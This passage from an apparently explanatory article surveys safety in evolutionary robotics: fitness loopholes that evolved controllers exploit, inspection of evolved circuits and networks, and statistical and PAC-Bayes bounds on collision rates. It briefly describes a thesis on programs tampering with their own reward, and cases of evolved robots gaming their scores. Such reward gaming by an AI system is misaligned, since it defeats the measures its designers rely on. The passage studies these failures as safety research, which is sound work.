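Averaging can weaken a constraint too. Nelson and colleagues report that each evaluation in the experiment with the holes combined three environments, two of which had no holes. If designers average the scores, a group that falls into a hole keeps its points from the other environments, and the zero becomes an ordinary penalty. The rule works as a constraint only if a fall in any run disqualifies the controller.

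None of these experiments tested all three methods on the same robot, so they don't show which produces the safest controllers. All three methods also use only the touches that happen in scored runs, so they don't measure how likely a touch is outside those runs.

Another approach keeps the fitness function unchanged but tries to maintain a varied population, in the hope that some of its members are safe. Nilsen (2021), in *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, a master's thesis from the University of Oslo, compared four evolutionary algorithms on two small simulated test problems, not robots, where a program could interfere with its own reward. Nilsen recorded a safety score alongside fitness and found that algorithms that searched for diverse behaviour were better at finding and preserving safe solutions than plain selection on fitness. However, the opportunity to tamper could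 also hinder learning of the intended task. A safe controller in the population helps only if the engineers have a separate measure of safety to identify it.

### Behaviour that nobody scored

If a score measures only the outcome, robots can reach that outcome in very different ways. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (October 2026), two simulated e-puck robots had to find a patch of food that they could detect only by driving over it. Each could send a one-bit signal, and the other could sense which direction it came from. The score counted only time over the food, so signalling did not directly raise it.

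Both robots in a pair used the same evolved network. The population held 48 networks and evolved for 150 generations, with six one-minute trials per network in each generation. In the first of three independent runs, robots signalled almost only while on the food. In the second, they never signalled and each searched alone. In the third, they signalled nearly all the time they were off the food and less steadily on it, which let the partner steer towards them.

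In 100 fresh trials, the best networks from the three runs spent 59%, 57% and 60% of the time on the food, so nobody could have told from their scores that they behaved differently. The differences mattered when the experimenter moved the networks from an arena one metre across to one of 1.5 metres. The network that signalled on the food lost only 5% of its score, while the beacon network lost 23% and the silent one 36%. Three runs are too few to estimate how often each strategy evolves, but they show that networks with similar scores can perform differently outside the conditions in which they were scored.

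Whether robots signal also depends on what they know. The one population with a compass that pointed to the food stopped signalling altogether. Earlier work described in *The value of information and the emergence of communication* found that signalling depends on the robots' interests as well. In 2007 Floreano, Mitri and colleagues evolved colonies of robots that foraged among food and poison, and communication appeared quickly when the robots were related or when selection acted on whole colonies. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) found that selection favoured suppressing information when the robots' interests conflicted. A designer who relies on robots to warn one another therefore has to look at how the algorithm shares out fitness, even if warnings are not part of the score.

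The e-puck study also bears more directly on safety, because in three runs evolution weakened the trigger for a built-in obstacle-avoidance reflex. In earlier runs, the robots had reflexes for exploring and for turning away from obstacles, and a fixed selector decided at each moment whether a reflex or the evolved network drove the wheels. These robots did worse, partly because the avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle. In the three further runs, evolution could adjust the selector, and the weight linking a detected obstacle to the avoidance reflex fell from about 0.9 to 0.79, 0.53 and 0.61.

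Selection may have weakened the safety reflex because the fitness score didn't reward it, but the evidence is weak. Evolution could change 17 settings of the selector, and random drift alone would push about four of them in the same direction in all three runs. The experiment also didn't count collisions, so nobody knows whether the robots with weaker reflexes hit each other more often. Still, the runs show that a reflex that evolution can adjust may not keep the strength its designer gave it.

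### Scores written by language models

Researchers now use language models to write the scores as well. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot that has to cross a crowd of moving people. It evolves the reward functions instead of the controllers. A language model writes candidate functions as short Python programs, then combines and revises the better ones. Reinforcement learning then trains a controller on each of the promising functions.

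Training a controller for every candidate function would take too long, so the first stage uses recorded journeys instead. It checks whether each function ranks them in roughly the right order, with success above partial progress and partial progress above collision. The functions that pass are used in short training runs, then in a few full ones. After each round, the language model receives the trained controllers' results on several measures and edits the code to fix their weaknesses.

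Zhao and colleagues do report safety apart from the reward. In their harder setting, where the behaviour of the simulated people varies, they compare the result with CrowdNav++, an existing method with a hand-written reward:

| Measure | Hand-written reward | EvoNav |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 89.35% | 93.22% |
| Collided | 7.88% | 4.47% |
| Ran out of time | 2.77% | 2.31% |
| Intrusion on people's space (lower is better) | 4.18 | 7.71 |
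| Distance kept from people (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The automatically written reward cut collisions by over 40%, although the robot still hit someone in about 1 in 22 journeys. Automation alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Eureka, an earlier system that also uses a language model to write rewards, had a collision rate of 10.03%, which was higher than the hand-written reward's.

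Reporting behaviour separately is better than quoting the reward alone, but it is not an independent check here, because collisions count in the first stage's ranking and later stages feed performance measures back to the language model. A measure that guides the search can become a target, just as a fitness function can. The arrival and collision figures also don't show that the robot intruded on people's space more than it did under the hand-written reward, including in the easier setting, where the intrusion figure rose from 3.06 to 8.89.

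## What can be learned by examining an evolved controller

The three e-puck networks scored almost equally but signalled differently. Could an engineer have found the difference by looking inside them? Every weight, rule or connection of an evolved controller is recorded, and an engineer can copy the controller, freeze parts of it and run it as often as necessary, but it is hard to work out from those pieces what the robot will do.

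### A circuit that depended on its chip

A well-known warning comes from an electronic circuit, not a robot. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Evolution could set 1,800 bits across 100 cells, but the circuit had no clock or outside components to time the tones. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

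Every candidate ran on the real chip. It received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its score depended only on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. A program picked cells at random, clamped each one (held its output at a constant value) and kept the clamp if the score did not fall. The circuit needed only 32 cells, but some of them had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of these badly degraded the circuit, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in the circuit diagram.

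The search also could not detect the small drop in score caused by clamping some of the cells in one corner, so it kept adding clamps until their combined effect was obvious. Thompson had to intervene by hand, watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time for stray spikes. Switching off parts one by one can therefore make several of them look unnecessary when the circuit needs them together.

The chip's temperature stayed within 5°C of about 31°C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. Moving the configuration to another part of the same chip lowered the best circuit's score by about 7%, although another member of the population worked almost perfectly there.

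Later work on the circuit explained most of its operation but not how it timed the tones. The high half of each input cycle reset the circuit to a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds. Measurements detected no activity for the rest of that half-cycle, yet shortly after it ended, the circuit responded to how long it had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. Even this partial understanding supported the claim that the circuit was very unlikely to work for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, because the reset made it start afresh at least a thousand times a second.

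A neural network running as software on an ordinary processor doesn't depend on stray coupling between cells. But the robot's sensors, motors and body are physical, and a controller evolved on a real robot can similarly come to rely on their quirks, which its list of weights doesn't record.

### A network of fourteen neurons

Software makes inspection easier because every internal value is available. Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, took one small simulated network apart in great detail. The agent moves left and right while objects fall towards it, and has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It has seven distance sensors, each feeding one sensory neuron, along with five neurons in the middle and two that drive the motors. Each neuron's state $s_i$ changes continuously:

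$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i+\sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\big)+I_i$$

Here $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron responds, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns a neuron's state into its output, $g_j$ and $\theta_j$ adjust that function, and $I_i$ is the sensor input. Evolution set the connection strengths and the other constants.

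The best network scored 99.83% on the 24 drops used for selection and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones. It did worst on circles dropped from two bands of starting positions between those used for selection.

To find out how the network worked, Beer used dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. He imagined an object held still at each point in the agent's field of view and calculated the steady speed the agent would eventually reach. The resulting map has areas where the agent moves to centre the object, areas where it moves away, and a central area where it comes to rest. He then drew the paths of real trials over the map. Because its neurons take time to respond, the agent lags behind the map, so it overshoots the object and swings back, scanning it from side to side. Trials with circles end in the resting area. Wider objects enlarge the areas of avoidance,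 so the agent moves away before it can settle.

The agent caught circles, which are 30 units wide, and avoided objects of medium width, but it often caught objects about 40 units wide, close to the diamond's 42.4. According to Beer's analysis, this was because the paths from left and right happened to meet in the resting area at that width. If so, they should meet again for diamonds wider than any used in evolution. Beer tested wider diamonds and found two more ranges in which the agent caught them, one from about 48 to 54 units and another starting at about 59. He also correctly predicted that cutting one connection at a critical moment would make the agent avoid circles.

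If the diamonds stood for things a robot must not touch, the wider ones would be a serious hazard. The 24 scored drops and the 10,000 random ones could not have revealed this hazard, because they used only the standard shapes. Inspecting the controller suggested which untested objects to try.

The network's behaviour also depends on the agent's surroundings. When Beer held an object still close to the agent, the agent centred the diamond and avoided the circle, the opposite of what it does with falling objects. When he swapped one shape for the other partway through a fall, the agent's commitment to catching or avoiding came and went until late in the trial, so there was no single moment of decision to look for. An engineer therefore can't simply find a neuron for "diamond" and check that it is connected to avoidance.

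Beer's analysis of one 14-neuron network took a 35-page article, following an earlier article on the experiments that produced it, and was still incomplete. He set aside one of the five middle neurons as unimportant, although removing it lowered the score on circles from 95.08% to 88.77%. That is reasonable for explaining a strategy, but a safety analysis could not ignore such a drop. He also considers it impossible to visualise the complete behaviour of the system, whose state has 16 dimensions, 14 for the neurons and two for the object's coordinates. He concentrated on the small part of this state space that the agent normally visits, so the analysis could have missed dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

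It was also unclear how far the findings would apply to other networks evolved for the same task. An engineer who fixes the fitness function and evolves again gets a new network, and may have to repeat much of the analysis. For larger networks, automated analysis is more realistic.

### Controllers built from named behaviours

Guido de Croon, a roboticist at Delft University of Technology, describes a demanding test of how well one understands a network in Robohub's *Evolutionary Approaches for Flying Robots with Guido De Croon* (2016). He had evolved a network that found the source of a smell in simulation. After studying it, he wrote what he took to be its strategy as a finite-state machine and ran that instead. The machine performed about as well, so he had probably captured the main strategy, though two controllers with similar average performance can still fail in different situations.

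The rewritten controller was so much easier to follow that De Croon decided to evolve readable controllers from the start. *Evolving Symbolic Controllers* had already tested a partly readable controller on a simulated Khepera. Its neural network chooses one of four actions (forward, backward, left or right) and a number that sets how fast or how far, rather than setting the motor speeds directly. An observer can read the sequence of actions, but the reasons for each choice remain in the network's weights.

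The readable actions made one fault easy to describe. The score rewarded speed and straightness, and a run ended when the robot hit something. In half of the first runs, the robot switched rapidly between forward and backward at full speed. Because the simulated robot had no inertia, this earned a high score while keeping it clear of every obstacle. The experimenters then changed the score to count only forward movement.

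In a second experiment, a supervising network chose among four evolved behaviours: avoiding obstacles, following light, sweeping the area and stopping. The robot had to explore, then return to a light to recharge before its battery ran out. Counts of how often the best supervisor used each behaviour showed that it almost never used "follow light". Instead, it used "stop" to turn towards the light and "avoid obstacles" to drive there. It could turn using "stop" because every version of that behaviour that evolved spun the robot rapidly on the spot. The score for stopping had measured only the movement of the robot's centre, so it did not penalise spinning.

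The label was therefore misleading. An engineer who read "stop when a person is near" in such a controller might approve it without knowing that the robot would spin round beside the person. A readable controller can be trusted only if somebody has separately checked that each behaviour does what its name says.

The experimenters also offered the supervisor useless and harmful behaviours, including one called "crash" that drove straight into the nearest wall. The evolved supervisors rarely used them. That is encouraging for performance, but a single use of "crash" near a wall would be enough to cause a collision. The arena had contained no obstacles, and when the experimenters added some, no controller could reach the charging area if an obstacle was in the way, even though the supervisors had an "avoid obstacles" behaviour.

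### A readable tree in flight

The rules in a behaviour tree can be read directly. Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014), in *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, evolved a tree for the DelFly Explorer, a 20-gram vehicle with flapping wings and two small cameras. The vehicle had to find a window in a room and fly through it. The tree's conditions compared camera measurements with thresholds, and its actions set the steering. A flight scored 1 if the vehicle got through the window and $1/(1+3e)$ if it did not, where $e$ was the final distance from the window's centre.

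The trees in the first generation had about 5,000 nodes on average. Selection favoured the smaller of two equally good trees, and the best tree after 150 generations had 32 nodes. The researchers removed the nodes that had no effect, leaving eight. The tree makes the robot turn slightly right by default, hard right when the walls are close, and moderately left when it detects the window. In 250 simulated flights, the evolved tree succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 82% for a larger tree designed by hand.

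Because the evolved tree had so few rules, its weaknesses were easy to find. It uses whether a window has been detected but not where the window is in the image. The vehicle can therefore drift off course, lose sight of the window and start its turn too close to the wall. The vehicle also turns away from the walls at a fixed distance, which lines it up well with a window in the middle of a wall in a square room. Scheper and colleagues expected this to work less well if the window or the size of the room changed.

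At first, neither tree got the real vehicle through the window. The researchers tried adjusting only the final approach, which failed because the approach depended on how the vehicle had turned away from the walls earlier. They then worked through the evolved tree rule by rule and made three changes:

- They relaxed the threshold for detecting a window, because the real cameras never reached the level of certainty that the tree required.
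- They changed the threshold for avoiding walls so that the turn began about 2.5 metres away in the 5-metre test room, instead of about 4 metres away in the simulated 8-metre room.
- They scaled down the steering, because the real vehicle could turn much more tightly than the simulated one.

Adjusting the evolved tree took about three flights of three minutes each, compared with eight for the hand-designed tree. The adjusted tree then succeeded in 54% of 26 flights and the hand-designed one in 46%, a difference of two flights, which is too small to show which was better. A person controlled the altitude in every flight.

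Being able to make such changes is an advantage over a neural network, where nobody would know which weight to alter. But the tree that flew had been changed by hand after it evolved, so the evolved tree's success rate in simulation did not apply to it. Each manual change requires new tests.

Reading the tree did not reveal every problem. In simulation, the evolved tree flew the vehicle through the window closer to the edge and at a sharper angle than the hand-designed tree did, because staying clear of the edge did not improve the score. The real room had draughts that the simulation did not, and when the vehicle failed, it typically hit the window's edge. De Croon told Robohub that readable trees were easier to adapt but did not close the reality gap. His team had since added wind to the simulation and was evolving the behaviour again.

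Building controllers from a restricted set of parts may help them transfer from simulation to real robots, whether or not people can read the controllers. Fewer options leave the search less freedom to fit the simulator's quirks. Scheper and colleagues cite an experiment by Francesca and colleagues that compared an evolved neural network with a state machine assembled from ready-made modules. The two performed similarly in simulation, but on real robots the network did significantly worse while the state machine kept its performance.

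### From a readable rule to a safe one

"Turn hard right when a wall is close" sounds like a safety rule. Whether it prevents a collision depends on quantities that the tree does not contain. Suppose the vehicle flies straight at a flat wall at speed $v$, takes a time $\tau$ to respond and then turns in a circle of radius $R$. If its wingspan is $b$, it needs roughly

$$d > v\tau + R + \frac{b}{2}$$

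of free space when the rule takes effect. The DelFly flew at 0.5 metres per second and had a wingspan of 0.28 metres. After the adjustment, it turned with a radius of about 1.25 metres and responded in about a second at most, so it needed up to 1.9 metres. A turn that starts 2.5 metres from the wall leaves at least 0.6 metres to spare. With the 2.2-second response assumed in the simulation, the same rule would need 2.49 metres and leave a margin of one centimetre.

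This calculation leaves out draughts, corners and uneven steering. It also assumes that the rule takes effect at 2.5 metres, but the tree adds up disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two camera images, which is larger for nearer objects. The cameras need visible texture to measure that shift, so the researchers draped newspapers over the walls of the test room. De Croon warned that completely plain walls could be a problem. Reading the rule alone would not show whether it takes effect too late in a particular room.

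A proof of safety would have to cover the vehicle, its cameras and the air in the room, as well as the behaviour tree. The tree is by far the easiest of these to describe, since it has eight nodes and no memory. Researchers have worked on using logic to prove properties of behaviour trees.

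## What a fitness score implies mathematically about safety

Engineers who cannot read a controller still have its score, and a score of the right form does limit how often the controller can collide. Suppose that no run can score more than 1 and that a collision takes $K$ points off. A run with a collision then scores at most $1-K$. If the controller collides with probability $p$ in scenarios from the scenario distribution, its true mean score $F$ satisfies

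$$F\le (1-p)\cdot 1+p\,(1-K)=1-pK$$

which rearranges to

$$p\le\frac{1-F}{K}$$

A controller with a true mean fitness of 0.9 therefore collides in at most 10% of runs if the collision penalty is 1, and in at most 0.1% if the penalty is 100.

The score limits the number of touches only if it has a cap. Without one, extra distance can offset any number of touches. The robot in the arena has a cap if its top speed is 0.3 metres per second, because it cannot cover more than 18 metres in a minute. Suppose it loses half a metre per touch and its score averages 15.5. It can then average at most $(18-15.5)/0.5=5$ touches per run. A robot that averages 12 metres and never touches anything gets a higher limit, 12 touches per run, because the formula counts every point below the cap as a collision penalty. The limit is informative only for controllers that score close to the cap.

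The penalty must also apply in full to every collision. Under Hoffmann and Pfister's score, a crash in the last instant of a run barely reduced fitness, so $K$ is effectively zero and a controller could crash in every run and still have a nearly perfect mean.

### The mean that evolution measures

The formula requires the true mean, but an evolutionary algorithm has only the average of the runs it scored. Suppose a controller scores 1 per run, minus 100 if it collides, and collides in one run in a thousand. Its true mean is 0.9, from which the formula gives the correct collision rate of 0.1%. In an evaluation of 100 runs, it has about a 90% chance of never colliding. Its measured mean is then 1, and the formula gives a collision rate of zero. If it collides once, its measured mean is 0 and the formula gives 1%, ten times the true rate.

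A larger penalty does not solve this problem. As $K$ grows, the calculated limit approaches the number of collisions divided by the number of runs, so the score effectively becomes a count of collisions. The uncertainty can be calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If clean runs score between 0 and 1, then 100 runs at 99% confidence require a margin of about 0.15 on the collision probability, whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000, and only more runs will reduce it.

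### Choosing the luckiest candidate

Selection makes the measured score even less reliable. A controller that fails in 5% of scenarios has a probability of $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$ of passing 20 independent ones. Among 1,000 such controllers, about 358 would pass all 20. An algorithm that keeps only those would discard the rest, even though all 1,000 are equally unsafe.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, explain that the best performer's measured result tends to exceed its true performance, which invalidates the usual confidence intervals, and they propose a correction. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the error. It concerns language models that revise themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to robots if true ability and measurement error both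 follow bell curves. When $M$ candidates take the same kind of test and the errors are independent, the winner's score exceeds its true mean on average by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_M$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between candidates, and $\kappa_M$ is the expected maximum of $M$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.51 for 100 candidates. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and half their variance comes from luck, the winner's score is about 0.13 too high. A winner with a measured score of 0.9 then has a true mean of about 0.77, and with $K=1$ the upper limit on its collision probability rises from 10% to about 23%.

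Evolution can accumulate solutions that scored well by luck. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) examines algorithms that collect many different good solutions and replace one only when another scores higher. A solution that got one lucky evaluation tends to stay, so the final collection consists mostly of lucky solutions that do worse when retested. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls such a collection an "illusory archive" and corrects it by running every solution many more times and rebuilding the collection from the new averages. Because rebuilding keeps the best new average in each category, the winner's curse still inflates the scores slightly.

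### Counting what the search could have reached

For a list of $M$ controllers that engineers write down before drawing any scenarios, the union bound handles selection. It says that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. A controller that fails in at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of scenarios passes $n$ independent ones with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so

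$$\Pr(\text{some controller this bad passes all } n)\le M(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With 1,000 controllers, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 20 scenarios, the right-hand side is 358, which tells us nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. With 250 scenarios it is about 0.003. Engineers could then choose, by any criterion, a controller that passed all 250 and be at least 99.7% confident that it fails in fewer than 5% of scenarios. The controllers can share the same 250 scenarios because the union bound does not require their results to be independent.

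The candidates in each generation depend on which members of the previous one did well, and so on the scenarios themselves, so they aren't fixed in advance. Suppose a mutation makes the robot swerve where its parent hit a chair in scenario 7. Selection keeps the mutation even if it causes collisions in situations that weren't scored. After many such repairs, the controller may pass every scored scenario because the search has fitted it to those scenarios. Different scenarios would have led the search to different candidates, so $M$ has to count every candidate the search could have reached, not just those it tested.

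*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a general way to do this count. If $k$ bits are enough to describe everything that earlier steps learned from the data, there are at most $2^k$ possible results, and the union bound can cover them all. Evolution could set 1,800 bits on Thompson's chip, which allows $2^{1800}$ configurations. A robot controller with that many bits would have to complete about 24,400 scenarios without a failure for us to conclude with 99% confidence that it fails in fewer than 5% of scenarios, compared with 90 for a controller chosen before the scenarios were.

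Testing the finished controller on fresh scenarios that played no part in the search requires far fewer scenarios, because the statistical bound then has to cover only one controller, however long the evolution took. But the scenarios stay fresh only until somebody acts on the result. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of passing a bad controller, and the engineers allow themselves ten attempts on the same scenarios. If the test reports only "fail" each time and they stop at the first pass, the chance of accepting a bad controller is at most 10%. If they watch recordings of the failures and repair what went wrong, they learn much more from each attempt, and the 10% bound no longer holds. Dwork and colleagues designed a test procedure for repeated use that reveals as little as possible. It confirms that a result agrees with the training data, or gives a deliberately noisy answer if it does not.

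Such checks have been less standard in evolutionary robotics than in other kinds of machine learning. *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counter-propagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation* (2020) said that the field had no accepted method for checking performance in new conditions. Some experiments did include a broad retest. For example, in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* (2017), Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi evolved neural networks to balance two poles on a simulated cart, while the slope, friction and starting position varied between trials. They kept the same set of trials throughout some experiments and drew a new set every generation or every 100 generations in others.

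Milano and colleagues then tested the evolved networks under 1,000 random conditions. Networks evolved on unchanging sets of trials did worse than those evolved on changing sets, even when each experiment used its best number of trials. Changing the set every 100 generations worked best. They attribute this to the time evolution needs to adapt to each set, so the differences do not directly measure how closely the networks fit particular trials. Only the retest estimates performance across the full range of conditions.

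Testing on fresh scenarios removes the effect of luck, but it does not correct a faulty simulator. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model is accurate overall and the analysts follow good practice, including keeping separate data for evaluation. But the option the model rates highest achieves nothing in reality, because the model is wrong about it. Feldt's aircraft-braking programs could likewise have passed any number of fresh landings in his faulty simulator.

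### The PAC-Bayes bound

The union bound treats every candidate equally and breaks down when there are infinitely many, as there are when a network's weights can be any real numbers. The PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can handle this case by covering a probability distribution over controllers instead of a single one. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, adapted it to robots:

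$$C_{\mathcal D}(P)\le C_S(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $P$ is the final distribution over controllers, from which the robot draws one at random for each new environment.
- $C_{\mathcal D}(P)$ is the true average cost of doing this across the scenario distribution $\mathcal D$. Costs run from 0 to 1, and if a collision costs 1 and any other run costs 0, this average is the collision probability.
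- $C_S(P)$ is the average cost in $N$ training environments, which engineers can calculate.
- $P_0$ is the prior, a distribution over controllers that the designers choose before seeing those environments. The bound holds for any prior, but a poor choice makes it loose.
- $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior.
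- $\delta$ limits the probability that an unrepresentative set of training environments makes the bound false.

With 1,000 environments, a divergence of 5 and 99% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.01 and the second term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5+\ln(2\sqrt{1000}/0.01)}{2000}}=\sqrt{\frac{5+8.75}{2000}}\approx0.083$$

If the controllers collide in 5% of training environments, their true collision probability is therefore at most about 13.3%. Four times as many environments would roughly halve this margin of 8.3 percentage points, to 4.2.

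The divergence plays the same role as the number of candidates in the union bound. If the prior gives equal probability to $M$ controllers and training puts all the probability on one of them, the divergence is $\ln M$. A divergence of 5 therefore corresponds to picking one controller out of about 148. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the bound holds for every final distribution at once, so the designers can choose theirs after seeing the training results.

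This is a problem for ordinary evolution, which usually produces one exact list of weights. Under a bell-shaped prior over real-valued weights, any single list has probability zero, so the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The designers have to release a probability distribution over controllers instead, or choose one from a finite set.

Majumdar and colleagues calculate their final guarantees with a tighter version of the bound, which differs most from the simple version when failures are rare. In the example above, controllers with no training collisions would get a limit of 8.3% from the simple version and about 1.4% from the tighter one. Both versions require the training environments and the later ones to be independent draws from the same distribution. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review that describes growing use of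 these bounds in robotics, therefore treats how the data were generated as central to any such guarantee.

### Guarantees for particular robots

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ground vehicle driving among 20 to 40 cylinders, a simulated arm grasping objects and a 75-gram drone flying among obstacles. All the guarantees in the table have 99% confidence:

| Task | Controllers and how they were optimised | Training cases | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
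|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | 50 fixed formulas, convex optimisation | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Ground vehicle | Formula with 10 adjustable numbers, gradient descent | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Grasping arm | Neural network, gradient descent | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone | 100 fixed formulas, convex optimisation | 1,000 | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

None of these controllers was evolved. Convex optimisation (a method that reliably finds the best solution to certain kinds of problem) set how often the robot should use each fixed formula. In the other two cases, gradient descent adjusted the numbers in small steps that reduced the objective function.

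The guarantees are valid but modest. The first vehicle hit something in about 1 in 11 five-second runs. More training environments brought the guarantee closer to the measured collision rate without making the vehicle much safer. With 10,000 environments, the guaranteed upper limit on its collision rate fell to 9.6%, while the measured rate was 8.3%. For the arm, failure means not lifting the object, so its success rate provides no evidence about injury or damage. The drone's guarantee came from simulated environments, and the 20 physical flights are a separate, much smaller check.

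The method can also cover evolved controllers. In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) used an evolution strategy to train networks that choose short manoeuvres based on camera and sensor data. The strategy produced a bell-shaped distribution over weights, which they used as the prior. They then drew a finite set of networks from it and used convex optimisation on a separate set of environments to decide how often to use each network. Because evolution never used those environments, the bound does not have to account for every network that evolution could have reached.

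With 4,000 environments in the second set, Veer and Majumdar obtained a cost limit of 21.55% for a simulated drone and 20.73% for a simulated four-legged robot. The measured costs were 18.43% and 17.81%. These limits apply to the cost, not to the probability of an accident. The drone's cost was the fraction of a 12-second flight that remained when it crashed, so a drone that crashed 80% of the way through every flight would have a cost of 20% and stay within the limit. As with Hoffmann and Pfister's score, a late crash is penalized very little. To limit the crash probability, the bound would have to use a cost of 1 for every crash.

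Engineers may also be uneasy about releasing a robot that picks its controller at random. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the bound that limits the average cost, under new disturbances, of a single controller drawn once from the final distribution. The engineers have to keep the controller they draw. If they draw twenty and keep the one that looks best, they are selecting again, and the stated confidence no longer applies to their choice.

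Majumdar and colleagues also derived a bound for conditions that differ from training by up to a stated limit. They trained the ground vehicle among obstacles that tended to be small and tested it among larger ones. With 5,000 training environments, the ordinary bound guaranteed 93.0% success under the training conditions. Allowing for the change in conditions lowered the guarantee to 80.3%, although the vehicle succeeded in about 91.8% of the changed environments. To rely on the lower figure, engineers would still need reason to believe that real conditions will stay within the stated limit.

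### Scoring the worst case

All of these bounds concern averages, but a fitness function could instead score the worst case. For the robot in the arena, the score would be the smallest value of the gap $g(c,s,t)$ between the robot and the nearest object, over every start in $S$ and every moment of the run:

$$R(c)=\min_{s\in S}\ \min_{0\le t\le T} g(c,s,t)$$

If $R(c)$ is positive, the robot touches nothing from any start in $S$. This is the safety property, so a positive score would guarantee safety within the model. Extra distance could not offset a touch, and the evaluation would cover every start in $S$. The designers would still need a separate score for the task, since a robot that stayed parked would also pass.

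The difficulty is computing $R(c)$. An evolutionary algorithm can run the controller from $n$ starts and record the smallest gap. This sampled score can overestimate $R(c)$ but never underestimate it, so safe runs from the tested starts don't guarantee safety from the untested ones.

Engineers can extend the test results to the starts in between if they know how quickly the gap can change. Suppose they prove that moving the start by 1 mm changes the smallest gap by at most 5 mm. If the smallest gap in the tested runs is 20 mm, every start less than 4 mm from a tested one is also safe. Covering a square metre of floor this way takes about 32,000 runs for one starting direction. Repeating them for each of 360 directions takes 11.5 million runs, and the engineers would still have to account for the angles in between. If the controller is a recurrent network, each internal value that can vary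 at the start adds another dimension to cover. The 5 mm limit also has to be proved, and there may be no such limit for a controller that passes an obstacle on the left or the right depending on a tiny difference in position.

Computing the worst-case score over all starts is therefore the same as the verification problem, and exact answers for neural networks can take a great deal of computation. A sampled gap can still guide a search, because it distinguishes a near miss from a run that stays well clear, while a collision count is zero for both. When Majumdar and colleagues trained the vehicle with ten adjustable numbers, they rewarded it for the smallest distance to an obstacle during each run, averaged over the training environments. Such an average can hide a collision, since a robot that keeps 30 cm clear in nine runs and hits something in the tenth still averages 27 cm. They used the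 distance only for training and calculated the guarantee from the collisions.

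## Evolving a controller together with a proof

A proof can cover the starting states that tests leave out, and a program that checks proofs can run inside the evolutionary loop. Each candidate is then a controller with a proposed proof of its safety, and the algorithm returns a pair only if it passes the check.

The checker is often an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of formulas. To check that a requirement holds everywhere, engineers have the solver search for a state that violates it. If the solver reports that no such state exists, the requirement holds throughout the model. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, stress that these solvers are sound, meaning they cannot report that no such state exists when one does.

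If the solver finds a failing state, the search can use this counterexample. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the cycle, known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner fits a candidate to a finite set of points, a verifier checks it over the whole domain, and any counterexample is added to the points for the next attempt. When the learner is an evolutionary algorithm, each counterexample lowers the score of every later candidate with the same fault. Engineers can also look for counterexamples by sampling, without a solver.

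### A robot that had to stay clear of a barrier

Johnson (2002) used a simpler check in *Genetic Programming with Guaranteed Constraints*. A simulated robot in a square arena 200 units wide had to stay close to a second, moving robot and to the right of a barrier that moved by up to 5 units per time step. Each evolved program was a list of 20 statements, such as "move one unit right", each of which applied either always or only when a sensor reading met some condition.

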